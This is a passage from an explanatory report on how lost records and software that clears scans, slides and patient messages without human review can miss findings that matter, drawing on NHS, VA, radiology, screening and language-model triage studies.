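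Changing who handles the records can create the same gap. In May 2015 NHS England told GPs to return misdirected letters to the sender, and it left forwarding out of its new contract with Capita, an outsourcing company. Some practices kept posting the letters to the old offices, which Capita now ran. Capita eventually put them into storage, and NHS England later counted about 373,000, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into clinical correspondence handling in the NHS* (2018). Another 5,000 to 10,000 were still arriving each month in late 2017. In the same way, senders could easily keep using an old inbox or filing system after a hospital replaces it.

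An organisation that measures delivery only as a percentage can overlook lost correspondence. Capita found that it had failed to send 3,591 items of cervical screening correspondence in 2017 because staff had not followed the process for uploading and checking data files. It sends more than nine million items a year, so its delivery rate would still have been about 99.96%. A clinical panel found no current evidence of harm. Comparing one office's list of items sent with another's list of items received would reveal such a gap much sooner than waiting for a patient to complain.

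### Comparing the harm

The VA's reviewers found harm far more often than the English GPs found even potential harm:

| | VA unknown queue | NHS SBS backlog |
|---|---:|---:|
| Records that reached nobody | 11,043 | about 709,000 |
| Records reviewed for harm | 1,286 | about 360,000 |
| Cases found | 149 adverse events | 1,788 of potential harm |
| Cases as a share of records reviewed | 11.6% | 0.5% |
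| Cases as a share of all lost records | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| Harm confirmed at that point | 149 | 0 |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of record. Clinicians place an order after deciding that a patient needs something, so most of the VA's orders were probably relevant. The 11.6% is therefore a rough estimate of how often patients suffer when a relevant record goes missing. The 0.5% is the rate across all the English items, many of which were forms or routine letters that would not have changed anyone's care.

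The two rates could differ even if losing a relevant record was equally dangerous in both places. If 5% of the English letters had been relevant, and losing one of those led to harm as often as losing an order did in Spokane, about 0.6% of all the letters would have led to harm. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured how many letters were relevant and most of the 1,788 cases may turn out harmless.

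The VA's figure is also uncertain because the inspectors did not explain how the reviewers chose the 1,286 orders. If those orders were typical, about one lost order in nine led to harm. If the reviewers picked the riskiest orders and the rest did no harm, the rate was nearer one in 74. The inspectors relied on the VA's data without checking it independently.

The two reviews defined harm differently as well. NHS England counted as harm a significant effect on a patient's prognosis, longer-lasting significant symptoms, or more intense or longer treatment. The VA's count included 95 events with no injury and no extra care, many of which might not have met the English definition. Without them, the VA's rate falls to 4.2% of the orders reviewed.

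Harm is also harder to assess when a review starts late. VA staff began theirs eight months after the launch, when they could still see what each doctor had ordered and whether the patient had received it. Some of the English letters were years old, and many of the patients had moved practice or died. A GP reading a five-year-old test result may find that another doctor has since repeated the test, or may be unable to tell what difference the first result would have made.

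### What carries over to AI

Neither percentage can be used to forecast how AI would perform, because the content of a record had little to do with whether it was lost. The VA's software misplaced orders because of the location a doctor had picked, and NHS SBS's letters went astray because of the address. Software that reads records and discards those that look unimportant should lose a smaller share of the ones that matter, though how much smaller depends on its sensitivity.

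The consequences for a patient are the same however the record was lost. The veteran in Spokane would have waited just as long if a classifier had marked his follow-up order as a duplicate and hidden it. An AI filing tool could cause such a delay even when working as designed.

AI could make losses easier to investigate, because software can log every record it discards and why. NHS SBS kept no log of how much misdirected post it received or what the post was. But a log alone is not enough. The unknown queue listed lost orders, but it did not help patients until hospital staff began to use it.

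These cases do not show whether AI has already harmed a patient by discarding a record, and such harm would be hard to prove. Someone would first have to connect the patient's illness with a record that nobody had read, then show that software had discarded it, even though it might be marked only as "filed" in the patient's notes. Investigators might be unable to reproduce the decision if the supplier had since updated the software or if a language model had made the decision.

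They would also have to show that a competent person would have acted on the record and that acting in time would have helped. Reviewers who already know that the patient became ill may find the warning in a letter more obvious than it would have been at the time. Many cases will have no clear answer, and NHS England's review had a separate outcome for patients for whom doctors were "unable to determine" harm.

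Staff may also record the failure as somebody's mistake. Remy attributed unfulfilled orders mainly to human error, even though the software had accepted the orders without a warning. If a clerk was supposed to supervise an AI filing tool, staff might blame the clerk in the incident report and not mention the tool, and a later search for harm caused by AI would not find the case.

An investigation also requires that the records still exist. VA clinicians could assess the lost orders because Cerner's software had stored them. NHS SBS destroyed 35 sacks of records, so nobody can assess those.

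## How often does software clear a scan or slide that mattered?

Most tests of software that discards records without human review have used medical images. Software clears an image when it labels the image normal and no person then looks at it. Images suit these tests because most departments have plenty of normal ones, and because a specialist can reread an old scan and say whether the software was right, which is much harder to do with an old phone message.

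Someone has to look at the cleared images to count the mistakes, so most studies have only simulated clearance. Radiologists or laboratory staff examined every image as usual, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if nobody had looked at the ones the software marked normal. A simulation can measure the software's accuracy, but not how people would behave if they relied on it. A GP who knows that only software has checked a film may trust a "normal" result less, or may not think about it.

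### Cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. Laboratory staff examine them under a microscope for signs of cancer, or of precancer that doctors can treat before it becomes cancer. In the 1990s NeoPath, an American company, developed a machine called AutoPap to scan the slides. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved it only for quality control in September 1995, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. Staff still read every slide, and AutoPap rescreened slides afterwards. If the machine overlooked an abnormal slide, the patient was no worse off than she would have been without it.

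NeoPath then asked to run AutoPap before anyone looked at the slides and to leave some slides unread by people. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against this and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath returned with data on about 31,500 slides. Medtech Insight's *In Brief* reported the company's claim that the data showed AutoPap was statistically superior to current practice at finding a range of abnormal smears. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*, and FDA approved the new use that May. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* said the study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories,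 so NeoPath may have left some of the 31,500 out of its analysis.

The approval statement, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allowed AutoPap to clear up to 25% of successfully processed slides without further review. The machine also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated high risk, and only trained staff working under a qualified supervisor could operate it. These conditions limited the share of slides that could go unread but set no limit on the number of misses among them.

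AutoPap later became FocalPoint (*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*). In the British trial *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), laboratories in Greater Manchester read slides from 48,271 women both by hand and with the help of a machine, either FocalPoint or a rival system. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results, so no slide went unread. FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides "no further review", and those slides accounted for 3.1% of the cases of moderate precancer or worse that the trial detected. A random 22% of the slides would have contained about 22% of the cases.

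The trial found such disease in 1.5% of the women whose slides had both readings. If the rate was the same among the slides that went through FocalPoint, about 0.2% of the cleared slides, or one in 500, came from a woman with disease. The true rate may be higher, because women had a detailed examination of the cervix only if at least one reading found something abnormal, so disease that both readings missed would not have been counted.

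Machine-assisted reading as a whole did worse than reading by hand, finding 8% fewer cases of moderate precancer or worse. According to Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, FocalPoint's imaging system showed staff ten small areas of a slide, and in the American approval study they examined the whole slide only if one of those areas looked abnormal. Most misses in the Manchester trial happened because staff failed to recognise abnormal cells that a machine had shown them. Kitchener and colleagues therefore advised against automated reading, but called the "no further review" option very reliable. They estimated that reading the slides marked "no further review" by hand would cost about £2,500 for each extra case found.

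The NHS screening programmes later approved the option, according to a company announcement reported by LabMedica. Before Wales introduced it, researchers checked what had happened to women in the years after their tests. *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019) compared 8,130 slides that FocalPoint had cleared with 93,473 that staff had read as normal. Over the next three years, precancer was about half as common in the machine-cleared group, and cancer was about equally common in both. Follow-up is a better test than a second reading because it can reveal disease that everyone missed. But staff had done a quality-control check on the slides in both groups, including those the machine had cleared. Cancer after a normal smear is also so rare that 8,130 slides provide little evidence about it.

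Changes to cervical screening have since weakened the case for leaving slides unread. According to IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, all four UK programmes now test first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection behind most cervical cancers, and laboratories mainly examine cells from women who have it. Disease is more common in those women, so leaving a fifth of their slides unread would probably miss more of it. FDA's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* describes a newer system, made by Hologic, that uses AI to assist the person who reviews the images.

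### Retinal photographs

Diabetic eye screening has gone further, with software that gives patients a result without a specialist reviewing the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, so people with diabetes need regular photographs of it. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which grades these photographs in an ordinary clinic. Depending on the result, staff either refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year. In a trial of 900 people in primary care, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest, judged against specialists' grading of more detailed images.

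In a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, about 1.6% of the software's negative results would be wrong. But the damage usually develops slowly, and the patient comes back for another photograph a year later, whereas a patient whose chest X-ray shows an early cancer has no repeat X-ray booked.

### What counts as a normal chest X-ray

Two Danish studies started much of the current interest in clearing chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them. Both tested software on X-rays that hospitals had already reported on. In the first, with 1,529 patients, the software detected 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while radiologists had detected 72.3% in their original reports.

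It achieved this by clearing only 8.5% of the films. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal films and ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones, so radiologists would have had 130 fewer to read.

The radiologists' score also depends on the study's strict definition of a normal film. According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), a film counted as normal only if it showed no abnormal findings, including long-standing changes and variations in anatomy. A radiologist who saw an old scar, judged it harmless and left it out of the report would count as having missed an abnormal film. Nash and colleagues say the profession has no agreed definition of a normal film, and a hospital comparing two products needs to know which definition each manufacturer used.

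The second study dealt with this by grading the misses. It used one film from each of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported, and sorted the films into "remarkable" and "unremarkable", so that trivial findings no longer made a film count as abnormal. The researchers first set the software to catch the same share of remarkable films as the original reports had, 87.2%. The software and the reports then missed equally often, but not equally badly:

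| Grade of the missed finding | Software | Original reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Clinically significant | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Clinically insignificant | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| All misses, as a share of remarkable films | 12.8% | 12.8% |

The software made twice as many critical misses as the radiologists. The radiologists' errors were less likely to affect the patient, perhaps because they knew why the doctor had ordered the film and looked hardest for what mattered.

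But a hospital would not use the software at that setting. Once the researchers set it to catch at least 95.4% of remarkable films, its critical misses fell to 1.1% or less, no worse than the radiologists'. Set to catch 99.9%, it would have missed about one of roughly 1,230 remarkable films and cleared about 180 of the 730 unremarkable ones. At 99%, it would have missed 12 and cleared about 340.

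This software's misses were worse than human ones at one setting but not at others. The researchers said the results needed checking in a prospective study.

### The same errors in different populations

The 2026 review by Vasilev and colleagues includes the first Danish study, the Emirati visa screening described earlier and nine others. It put the software's overall sensitivity at 97.8% and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. The counts it gives for each study can be used to work out how many of the cleared films were abnormal:

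| Setting | Films | Abnormal | Cleared | Abnormal films that were cleared | Cleared films that were abnormal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.10% |
| UAE, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| South Korea, health screening | 5,887 | 11.0% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 0.71% |
| Netherlands, hospitals | 1,670 | 13.5% | 53.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
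| Singapore, hospital | 20,944 | 60.7% | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Denmark, hospitals | 1,529 | 71.9% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |

The software in the Danish study cleared the smallest share of abnormal films, yet one in 13 of the films it cleared was abnormal. The software in the Indian study cleared a third of all abnormal films, but only one in a thousand of the films it cleared was abnormal, because hardly anyone in that population had anything wrong. A supplier that quoted only the last column could make the Indian result look far better than the Danish one. A hospital that bought the software from the Indian study on that basis and used it on emergency patients would miss many abnormal films.

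The review's averages don't help much in estimating the work saved. It lists 28% as the share of all films cleared in the Danish study, but that is the share of normal films cleared. It also calls its overall figure of 42.3% a weighted average, but the figure is the simple mean of the percentages in its table, which gives the smallest sample (810 films) as much weight as the largest (1.3 million).

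Only one large study in the review took place under live clinical conditions. It covered 575,549 films from preventive screening in Russia, and Vasilev led both the study and the review. The software cleared 54.8% of the films, or roughly 315,500, and 290 of those (0.09%) were abnormal. The cleared films were probably still read, since someone must have checked them to get that count.

The review gives this study a specificity of 100%, which would mean that all 260,058 films the software kept were abnormal. That would put the share of people with an abnormal film at routine screening at 45%, but the review's introduction says the usual range is 1% to 20%. More likely, many of the kept films were normal, and the calculation counted them as abnormal because the software had kept them.

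That would also make the software's sensitivity look higher than it was. If between 1% and 20% of the films were abnormal, the 290 abnormal films it cleared would be between 0.25% and 5% of all the abnormal ones, not the 0.1% implied in the review. The reviewers rated their own study as having a low risk of bias and the Indian and Emirati studies as having a high risk.

### Two tests on British films

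British researchers have separated serious misses from trivial ones in larger sets of chest X-rays. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) tested software on 4,654 X-rays that GPs had requested. The software cleared about 930 as normal, but 36 of those were abnormal. The preprint reports an error rate of 0.77%, calculated over all the X-rays, but the rate among those cleared was 3.9%.

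Radiologists who audited the 36 films judged none of the abnormalities clinically significant, but 930 films are too few to prove that serious misses are very rare.

A larger test suggests that serious misses do happen. In a twelve-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, software from the company Annalise analysed 63,083 adult films without affecting patients' care, while radiologists reported the films as usual. The software classed 12,422 films (20%) as normal. For about 6% of those, a language program that sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal classed the report as abnormal. Experts reviewed these cases, set aside 412 in which the language program had mislabelled the report, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

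The trial's estimated rate of clinically significant misses is 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 films. Among the 12,422 films that nobody would have read, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. At that rate, a batch of 930 cleared films would contain no clinically significant miss about one time in ten, so the GP study's clean result is consistent with the trial's.

The hospital in the earlier example has 100,000 films a year and stops reading 20,000 of them. If one in 400 of those cleared films has a clinically significant finding, the hospital would miss about 50 a year. Radiologists spending 45 seconds on each cleared film would need about five hours to catch one. At the 10.8 seconds that faster readers took over normal films, they would need little more than an hour. For the low-scoring Californian mammograms, the figure was almost 23 hours per cancer. Not every significant finding is as serious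 as a cancer, but on these figures chest X-rays in a general hospital are less suitable than screening mammograms for clearing without a radiologist's review.

The trial cannot show whether radiologists would have done better or worse overall, because it used their reports as the starting point. A finding that both the radiologist and the software missed would not appear among the disagreements. Most findings the software missed were subtle or overlapped with other structures, and people often miss such findings too.

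### One reader fewer, or none

Two people normally read each mammogram in British breast screening, so if software replaces one of them, a person still looks at every image. Bernstein and colleagues simulated removing the only reader, which is a much bigger step. Evidence for replacing one of two readers does not show that removing the only one is safe.

The GEMINI study, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, covered 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read every mammogram as usual while a commercial system called Mia ran in the background. The researchers then modelled several ways of using Mia to save work. In one, Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need further tests. This would have cut human readings by 37%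 and recalls by 12.2%, and the remaining readers would still have found all 106 cancers that routine reading found. In another, Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, whether for or against further tests. This would have cut human readings by 44%, but one cancer would have been missed.

Losing none of 106 cancers is a good result, though the true loss rate could be almost 3%. Some researchers were affiliated with Kheiron, which developed Mia, or with another company, DeepHealth, but the analysis took place in a secure workspace that kept it independent of the vendor.

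One part of GEMINI did change women's care. When Mia flagged a mammogram for recall and the two readers had not, another group of readers looked at it again. They reviewed 1,345 women's images, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. Readers had already discussed four of those 11 women and decided not to recall them. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a service combining this extra check with the modelled saving could find 10.4% more cancers than now and still cut reading by up to 31%. A service that used Mia only to save work would not have found the extra cancers, because nobody would have looked at those mammograms again.

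Nearly a third of the women's mammograms never reached the software. An old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the system did not send images from 4,992 women to Mia. None of these women were disadvantaged, because two people read their images anyway. If the service had already stopped using second readers, staff would have had to notice the missing results and find someone to read the images.

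Another 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those that reached Mia, fell outside its intended use, so it could not assess them. If two people read all of these, the 37% saving falls to about 33%.

De Vries and colleagues say trials and programmes elsewhere report similar results. In the AI arm of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one person or two would read it, so every woman still had at least one human reader. In an analysis of 80,033 women, using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 than standard reading and reduced reading by 44.3%. The breast screening programme in Denmark's capital region, which uses AI routinely, also finds one more cancer per 1,000 and has cut reading by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%.

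Counting only the cancers found at screening leaves out any that people and software both overlook. Some of those turn up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. British women wait three years between screenings, and GEMINI's three-year follow-up was not available when the study came out in March 2026, so its "all 106 cancers" so far includes only those that two people could see.

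### When disease is common

Prostate scans are harder to clear safely, because many of the men who have them turn out to have cancer. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) tested a cautious approach on 1,612 MRI scans from two Dutch hospitals and one Norwegian one, about a quarter of them from men with clinically significant cancer. Fifteen versions of the same model assessed each scan. If their answers were close together, the software would report the scan on its own, whether or not it found cancer. Otherwise, a radiologist would read it.

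The software could have taken over the reading of 20% of the scans at one Dutch hospital and 10% at the other without finding fewer cancers, but only if the hospitals accepted a drop in specificity of up to ten percentage points. With a limit of five points, the study found no significant benefit at any of the three hospitals, and at the Norwegian hospital it found none at either limit.

At the hospital where the software would have cut the number of scans radiologists read by 20%, 514 of the 689 scans showed no significant cancer. A ten-point fall in specificity would mean up to 51 more false alarms, many of which could lead to a biopsy, while radiologists would read about 138 fewer scans. Radiologists had found 77% of the scans the software would have taken over at that hospital suspicious enough to recommend a biopsy, so it was not mainly clearing healthy men.

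The reference standard also favoured the radiologists. Men whose scans they had rated low-risk did not have a biopsy, and the study counted them as free of significant cancer. If the software had spotted a cancer that a radiologist had missed in one of those men, it would have counted as a false alarm. Fransen and colleagues concluded that each hospital would need its own threshold, so installing such a system with the supplier's settings is risky.

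### Where films go unread now

British hospitals cannot yet leave chest X-rays unread because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the UK's rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off each report. In Europe, the company Oxipit has a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device in the European Union, for software that on its own reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. The mark does not show how many hospitals have stopped reading the X-rays that the software clears.

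Nash and colleagues, who support careful adoption, propose letting doctors ask a radiologist to look at any film the software has cleared. This would help when a doctor already suspects something, but it would help less when the doctor sees the word "normal" and stops looking.

A chest X-ray that the software clears correctly can still matter. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose X-ray is normal. The patient may still need a CT scan, because an X-ray does not show every lung cancer. A radiologist who also reads the request can recommend one, but software that looks only at the image cannot. Clearing that X-ray would count as a success in every chest X-ray study described here.

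## How reliably can software sort messages, referrals and letters?

The smoker with the normal X-ray needed someone to read the doctor's request as well as the image. Much of what hospitals and GP practices receive is text like that request, and language models can now sort it by urgency. There is less evidence on how well they do this than on how well software sorts scans. The largest chest X-ray tests covered more than a million films, while most of the tests described here used a few hundred messages.

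### From free text to a category

The simplest way to sort text with a language model is to describe the categories in a prompt. Zhou and Li (2026) did this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using messages that patients had sent to an online consultation service. Their prompt defines four categories: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. It tells the model to judge by the most severe sign in the message and to pick the more urgent category if unsure between two. The model returns one label, a confidence level and a flag for missing information. Developers can also put labelled examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Zhou and Li tested prompts with zero, four and twelve examples.

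Zhou and Li also trained a classifier called BioBERT on 700 messages labelled by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When two researchers checked Claude's labels on 300 other messages, they changed 38% of them, so BioBERT probably learned from many wrong labels. Software can also rank messages against each other without using categories.

The lowest category, self-care, matters most for safety. In Zhou and Li's scheme, these messages need no clinical response, so a practice could let the software close them or reply with standard advice without anyone reading them.

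### Why text is harder than images

A message contains only what the patient thought to write, whereas a chest X-ray shows the lungs whether or not the patient thinks they matter, and even a blood pressure reading sent from home is a measurement. In one message in Zhou and Li's set, the patient asks for help with a bad attitude, then brings up money troubles, and mentions constant thoughts of suicide only at the end.

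*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems at Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer families' questions over WhatsApp. The messages are short, mix languages and often leave out context. One sender wrote only that the operation date had passed and nine months were complete. The message named no symptom, but Noora's clinicians classed it as an emergency because the pregnancy was overdue.

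Urgency also depends on facts outside the message. A fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented patients. One has a mild headache and dizziness, which would sound minor if he hadn't had a mini-stroke six months ago. Another has minor bruising and bleeding, and takes warfarin, a drug that thins the blood.

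There is little sign so far that giving the model the patient's record helps, though it ought to. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) attached real, anonymised records to messages that experts had written for the study, and some of its models ranked the messages about as well without the records. At Noora, having the model infer extra context from the message, such as the stage of pregnancy, made no measurable difference to accuracy. Both tests were small, and a record may change the answer for only a few patients, who could include the woman on warfarin.

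Clinicians also disagree about the right label. Two of Noora's clinicians separately decided whether each of 769 messages was an emergency, and they agreed on 83%. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.63. In Gatto and colleagues' study, two experts judged which message was more urgent in each of 20 pairs, and they disagreed on three.

Software tested against such labels cannot score perfectly, and some of its "errors" will be cases on which clinicians disagree. None of these studies followed patients to see who became ill, whereas a study of cancer scans can use biopsies to check whether a scan showed cancer.

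### When two models agree

Zhou and Li tested six language models on 300 messages, including 26 emergencies. For each of four categories, they combined the share of the messages a model found with how often it was right when it chose that category, then averaged the results into one score. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5 given twelve examples, scored 0.475 out of 1.

It labelled 17 of the 26 emergencies correctly and put the other nine in the category for review within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician would have read those nine, though perhaps too late. None of the four best language models put an emergency in either of the two lowest categories, whereas BioBERT put eight there. But with only 26 emergencies, the language models' true rate of such errors could be as high as 11%.

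Zhou and Li then simulated a system that accepts a label only if two models agree on it and passes every other message to a person. If such a system closed only the messages that both models labelled self-care, it would have discarded between 47 and 75 of the 300:

| Pair of models | Both chose self-care | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 1 | 2.1% |
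| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B (4 examples) | 52 | 3 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 3 | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B (4 examples) | 72 | 6 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B (12 examples) | 75 | 7 | 9.3% |

The pairs that would have discarded the most messages were also wrong most often. None of the wrongly discarded messages was an emergency, but all needed at least an appointment.

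Agreement was much less reliable for urgent messages. When two models agreed that a message needed review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only 24% to 27% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Llama, for example, agreed on 66 such messages and were right about 17. At least 33 of the other 49 were less urgent than the models rated them, probably because the prompt favours the higher category in doubtful cases. These false alarms mostly waste staff time. Some of the other misclassified messages may have been emergencies, and those patients could have waited up to two days.

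The result for self-care could be better or worse in a real inbox. Zhou and Li searched by keyword for serious messages, so their set probably contained more of them than a real inbox would. With fewer serious messages, a smaller share of the discarded messages would have been discarded wrongly. But no clinician made the final decision on the labels. One example in the prompt describes a girl who has turned pale and stopped responding four times in a year. The researchers labelled it a routine appointment because her brain scan and other tests were normal, but a doctor might well have rated it higher. All six models were small or cheap, and larger ones may do better.

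A second model cannot supply missing information, though. If a patient on warfarin mentions only a few bruises, both models get the same harmless-looking message and may well agree on self-care. Zhou and Li suggest testing automatic acceptance for self-care messages, with audits, and keeping people in charge of the rest.

### Ranking the inbox

Gatto and colleagues use software to judge which of two messages is more urgent, rather than assign each message to a category. For an inbox of 30 messages, the software compares all 435 possible pairs and puts the message most often judged more urgent at the top. It runs each comparison twice, with the messages in opposite orders, because the order affects some models' choices.

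Gatto and colleagues used clinicians' replies to determine the correct urgency of real patient messages from an American hospital. A language model sorted the replies into six levels, from most urgent, if the clinician had told the patient to go to the emergency department, to least urgent, if the clinician had said that no treatment was needed.

The best model picked the more urgent message in 77% of 566 pairs of real messages, where guessing would give 50%. It was right in 92% of pairs that were at least four urgency levels apart and in 72% of pairs that were closest in urgency. Gatto and colleagues removed pairs in which the replies did not make the right answer clear. A clinician's inbox will include many such pairs, so the model would probably be less accurate there.

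The usual score for a ranked list rewards placing urgent messages near the top but doesn't properly penalise placing one last. Gatto and colleagues therefore also scored each list in reverse and subtracted the result, so a model lost points for urgent messages at the bottom. Hospitals comparing products would need a similar measure, because a list can score well overall even if a message about a heart attack is ranked last.

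Gatto and colleagues assume that clinicians answer every message, but they warn that new arrivals could keep pushing a low-ranked message down the list, and suggest taking waiting time into account. They did not test the ranking as a way for hospitals to decide which messages to leave unread.

### Symptoms first, then rules

Noora Health's nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy, mothers and newborn babies. Their original software gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked whether each message was an emergency. It caught 56.5% of the emergencies in a test. (Jagga and colleagues call this share recall, which is another word for sensitivity.)

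In the new system, one model translates the message into English, and a language model then picks out symptoms from a list of 184, using 745 phrases that patients commonly write. An ordinary program then applies 231 rules written by Noora's clinicians. For example, burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever, and reduced movement of the baby counts as one from the second trimester onwards.

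Jagga and colleagues also tested a simpler change, which was to put the clinicians' rules in the prompt and let the language model decide. These are the results on 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies. The false alarms are calculated from the published rates:

| Method | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Danger signs in the prompt | 83 (56.5%) | 64 | 44 |
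| Clinicians' rules in the prompt | 123 (83.7%) | 24 | 87 |
| Symptoms extracted, then rules applied | 119 (81.0%) | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from writing down the rules that clinicians already followed. Taking the decision away from the language model did not measurably change accuracy, but it made errors easier to trace. In one case, the system missed a pregnant woman whose blood pressure had risen to 167. The language model had correctly identified her severe high blood pressure, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was enrolled under general health. The clinicians could fix this by widening the rule, but until they did, the system would miss every woman in the same position.

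The new system still missed about a fifth of the emergencies. Allowing for chance, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 26%. Noora can tolerate this because its nurses still handle every message, and the software only helps them spot the urgent ones.

Between its launch in June 2026 and the study's publication, the system sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of these flags as false alarms, whereas 38% of the flags in the test were false alarms. The share may be lower because the messages differed or because nurses accepted flags that the clinicians would have rejected. Jagga and colleagues say nurses work under time pressure and may not follow the protocol perfectly when they correct the software. Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but this is weak evidence that misses have not increased, because nurses who leave false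 alarms uncorrected may also leave missed emergencies unreported.

If the system caught 81% of emergencies in use, as it did in the test, it failed to flag roughly 4,100 to 5,500 of them. The lower estimate is based on the test's rate of false alarms and the higher one on the nurses' rate. Roughly one in every 23 to 30 unflagged messages would have been an emergency. If Noora had let the software close unflagged messages, nobody would have read those messages.

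### A simulated outpatient queue

Gupta and colleagues simulated a six-hour session at a district hospital in Jabalpur, India, where patients normally see a doctor in order of arrival. They invented 368 patients, gave each an urgency level and had Claude Sonnet, a language model, rate their urgency as well. For the 248 patients without a medical history on file, the model matched the intended level in 69.0% of cases. It rated 6.5% too high and 24.6% (61 patients) too low.

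Gupta and colleagues defend the 24.6% by saying that most of these patients moved from medium to low urgency and had routine complaints, such as mild muscle or joint pain. They call the model's ratings conservative and clinically defensible. Some of the ratings may well be defensible, but Gupta and colleagues give no clinician's assessment of the 61 cases. "Conservative" also doesn't fit well, because the model was almost four times as likely to rate patients too low as too high.

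Gupta and colleagues also contradict themselves in this defence. They write that the model rated no critical patient without a history too low, then discuss one it rated medium. The results section confirms she had no history on file. She was one of 13 critical patients, which gives a miss rate of 7.7%. Gupta and colleagues compare this with disagreement of 10% to 15% between people doing triage. But people can disagree in either direction and at any level of urgency, so that range is not a benchmark for missing critical patients. With only 13 critical patients, the true miss rate could be as high as 36%.

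The missed patient had white discharge with itching and burning. These symptoms usually point to a common infection, so the model's rating looks more sensible than the label. This casts doubt on the labels used to calculate every other figure, including the 69.0%. A hospital therefore cannot use the study to estimate how often the model would underrate real patients.

The model scored much higher on patients with a history, raising the urgency of 118 out of 120. But Gupta and colleagues had written all 120 cases with mild symptoms that hid something serious, so a program that raised the urgency of everyone with a history would have scored 100%.

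Moving so many patients up to high urgency also made that group wait longer. In the simulated sessions, the number rated high urgency grew from 36 to about 178, and their average wait was 52 minutes, compared with about one minute under a simple system of fixed rules. Every simulated patient was still due to see a doctor, so a low rating meant only a longer wait.

### Referrals and letters in daily use

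Mayo Clinic's Arizona campus receives more than 60,000 referrals a year. Firman says in *Accelerating Hope*, an article in Mayo's own magazine, that some of the faxes run to a hundred pages and that checking them used to take two or three people. In July 2024 Mayo introduced the referral tool described earlier, and it says staff now process referrals for serious or complex conditions in less than 24 hours.

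Mayo Clinic's *From fear to a phone call in 2 hours* is about Karen Koellner, who found a lump in her armpit. Software flagged her referral as urgent, staff called her within two hours, and she turned out to have stage 3 breast cancer.

Staff still check the tool's summary of every referral, but they don't have to read every page, which is much of the reason for using it. Neither account reports how often the software fails to flag an urgent referral, and the hospital's magazine would be unlikely to feature a patient whose urgent referral was left in the ordinary queue.

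Other hospitals use software earlier, to identify the type of each document. At Cleveland Clinic (2026), a system made by Luminai identifies which incoming documents are referrals, matches them to patients and copies them into the record for follow-up. If it mistook a referral for an ordinary letter, the booking staff might not know that anyone was waiting, as happened with the lost orders in Spokane. Penn Medicine (2025) has built a system to take in and file faxes, and processes between 8,000 and 9,000 a day, so an error rate of 1% would affect 80 to 90 documents daily.

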